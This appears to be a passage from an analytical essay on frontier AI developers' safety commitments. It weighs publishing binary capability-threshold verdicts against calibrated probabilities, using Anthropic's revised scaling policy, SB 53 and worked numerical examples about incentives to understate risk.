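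Anthropic's own commitment is a less encouraging example. When a critic complained that the company hadn't made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026. Outsiders could check the promise against the company's conduct, as the argument for verdicts requires, but they couldn't stop the company from rewriting it. Drake Thomas, another employee, told critics that Anthropic's early statements had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement. He added that it had been extremely hard to specify sensible, crisp thresholds years ahead.

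### How an expensive promise distorts the verdict

A promise to act on a verdict also gives the company a reason to avoid that verdict. GovAI reports this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the 2026 change, since reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He had advocated the change for a year, so he had a reason to describe the old policy unfavourably. But a senior employee gains little by admitting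 that there was commercial pressure on his company's safety verdicts, and his account fits the incentives Anthropic faced.

He still thinks commitments can be useful, and credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak in the areas it covered. That work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and they cooperated because there was a public goal with the leadership's support. The goal was ambitious but achievable. In his view, the company could reach the next level of security only by pausing for years or restricting its models so severely that the effect was similar.

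The size of the promised action affects whether a company will report a crossing honestly, as some invented figures show. Suppose that declaring a crossing would force a pause costing the company $5 billion, and that a false denial would cost it $20 billion in lost trust if discovered, with a 10% chance of discovery. A company that cared only about money would deny the crossing, because its expected loss would be $2 billion instead of $5 billion. If declaring a crossing only meant installing classifiers for $100 million, the same company would declare it. To make the company declare a crossing that would force the pause, outsiders would need at least a 25% chance of catching a false denial, and a bare yes or no gives them very little evidence to check.

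Anthropic responded by weakening the link between the finding and the action. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in risk reports when a conclusion doesn't trigger severe consequences that the company has imposed on itself. That is plausible, and it would also apply to a published probability with no action attached, because the company would have less reason to bias the number.

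### A break-even probability as a commitment

Supporters of probabilities can reply that a probability doesn't have to leave room to argue about what to do. A developer can publish its break-even probabilities before it tests a model and promise to follow them. Using the figures from the earlier three-action example, it would promise to apply safeguards above 1.25% and to withhold the model above 50%. An estimate of 55% would then oblige it to withhold the model as clearly as an announcement that the model had crossed a threshold.

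The obvious objection is that estimates would cluster just below the published line. If an estimate of 55% means losing a year's revenue and 48% doesn't, evaluators will hear many good arguments for 48%. This seems likely, for the same reasons that Karnofsky felt pressure over verdicts. Publishing the line moves the pressure from the verdict to the estimate without reducing it.

Small distortions near the break-even probability do fairly little harm, though, because the two actions have equal expected costs at that point. If the developer believes the probability is 55% but publishes 48%, it releases the model with safeguards at an expected cost of 12, compared with 11 for withholding it. A developer that publishes only a verdict can hide a much larger distortion. If it believes the probability is 90% but announces that the model hasn't crossed the capability threshold, releasing the model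 has an expected cost of 19, compared with the same 11 for withholding it. It could also falsely publish 48%, but it would then have to explain away much stronger evidence than in the first case.

A cluster of estimates just below a developer's line can also suggest that the estimates aren't honest. If honest estimates near the line are equally likely to fall on either side of it, six published estimates within a few points of the line would all fall below it by chance only about 1.6% of the time. This is a weak safeguard, because a developer may take years to produce six such estimates.

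The line is easier to manipulate than the estimate. If the developer in the example assumes that safeguards prevent 85% of the loss instead of 80%, the break-even probability for withholding rises from 50% to about 67%. Changing one optimistic assumption by five points moves the line by about 17 points, which is more than most people could shift a probability estimate without embarrassment. So the developer should publish its assumptions along with the line, ideally with someone else's estimate of how well the safeguards work. It also shouldn't apply a new line to a model it has already begun to test, a point Mowshowitz makes about pending releases.

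Dividing the developer's response into smaller steps would weaken the evaluator's incentive to understate the probability. If the developer limited access to vetted users when the probability exceeded 27%, and withheld the model only at much higher probabilities, lowering an estimate by a few points would save the company much less.

### Lawsuits and headlines

Companies have another reason to avoid numbers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) suggests that people use vague wording partly because numbers make them accountable and expose their errors. After an attack, a lawyer for the victims could quote a published estimate of 30% and argue that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The break-even calculation might look even worse, since it compares the company's costs with harm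 to other people.

It is hard to predict how much this would matter in court. A company that says "We could not rule it out" also shows that it knew of a possible danger. If a developer published its reasoning and followed its own rule, it might more easily show that it had taken reasonable care. A developer that published only "not crossed" while keeping a private estimate of 30% might appear to have concealed something.

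California's SB 53 complicates the choice because it penalises developers that break their own frameworks. A line at 50% would be much easier to enforce than a promise about models that "significantly help" novices. That would strengthen the promise but also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep the line out of the framework. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, so a line in its voluntary policy might not have the same legal force. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, in which a developer that feared publicity could at least give officials its probabilities.

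Readers may also mistake which event a probability refers to. Suppose a developer reports a 12% chance that its model is above the threshold, and a journalist reports this as a 12% chance of a biological attack. With the figures from the risk-budget example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe with safeguards in place would be 0.12 × 0.2%, or 0.024%, so the journalist would overstate it 500-fold. The developer can make this mistake less likely by giving both figures in the same sentence. Readers can also misread a verdict of "has not crossed" if it is given alone.

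### Three reports on one model

Suppose a developer has defined its threshold by a reference trial and has tested a model called M. Before testing, its evaluators gave M a 20% chance of being above the threshold. The test results are about 1.7 times as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it, which raises the probability to 30%, with a plausible range of 15% to 45%. The costs are those of the three-action example, and the developer releases M with safeguards. It could report this in three ways:

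- **Verdict alone.** M has not crossed the threshold. The policy promises to withhold any model that has.
- **Probability alone.** There is a 30% chance that M is above the threshold, plausibly 15% to 45%. The developer also publishes the starting probability and the strength of the test results.
- **Verdict with both probabilities.** M has not crossed, because the developer's best estimate is 30% and it announced before testing that it would count a model as having crossed above 50%. It also publishes the costs behind the 50%.

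| What an outside reviewer could check | Verdict alone | Probability alone | Verdict with both probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer keep its promise? | Yes, if she trusts the verdict | No, because it promised nothing | Yes, if she trusts the estimate |
| How close was the decision? | No | No, because she doesn't know the line | Yes, 20 points below the line |
| Does the estimate follow from the test results? | No | Yes | Yes |
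| Did the developer weigh the two errors reasonably? | No | Barely; she can infer only that its line for withholding is above 30% | Yes |
| Is M really above the threshold? | No | No | No |

The differences become clearer when new evidence arrives. Suppose the reviewer runs her own independent test and gets a result three times as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it. If she has only the verdict, she can't tell whether her result should change it. With the probability, she can calculate that 30% becomes 56%, but the developer can reply that it is still comfortable releasing M. When the developer has also published its line, the same calculation shows that its own rule requires it to withdraw M, or to explain what is wrong with her test. (If she applies her result to the whole range, it becomes 35% to 71%, so the developer also needs to have said that its best estimate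 decides.)

Suppose the evaluators' honest estimate had been 60% and the executives wanted to release M anyway. If the report gave only a verdict, they would need to change one word. If it gave only a probability, they could print the true 60% and argue that the benefits justified the release. If they had also published a line at 50%, they would have to get the estimate below it. Starting from 20%, an estimate of 60% means that the test results were six times as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it. To reach 48%, the evaluators would have to claim that the results were only about 3.7 times as likely, and a reviewer with the test data could ask them to defend that figure.

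She needs the data for this, and a developer can now largely decide whether she gets it. GovAI observes that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company judges its redactions significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested one for the August risk report, but according to Mowshowitz it did not.
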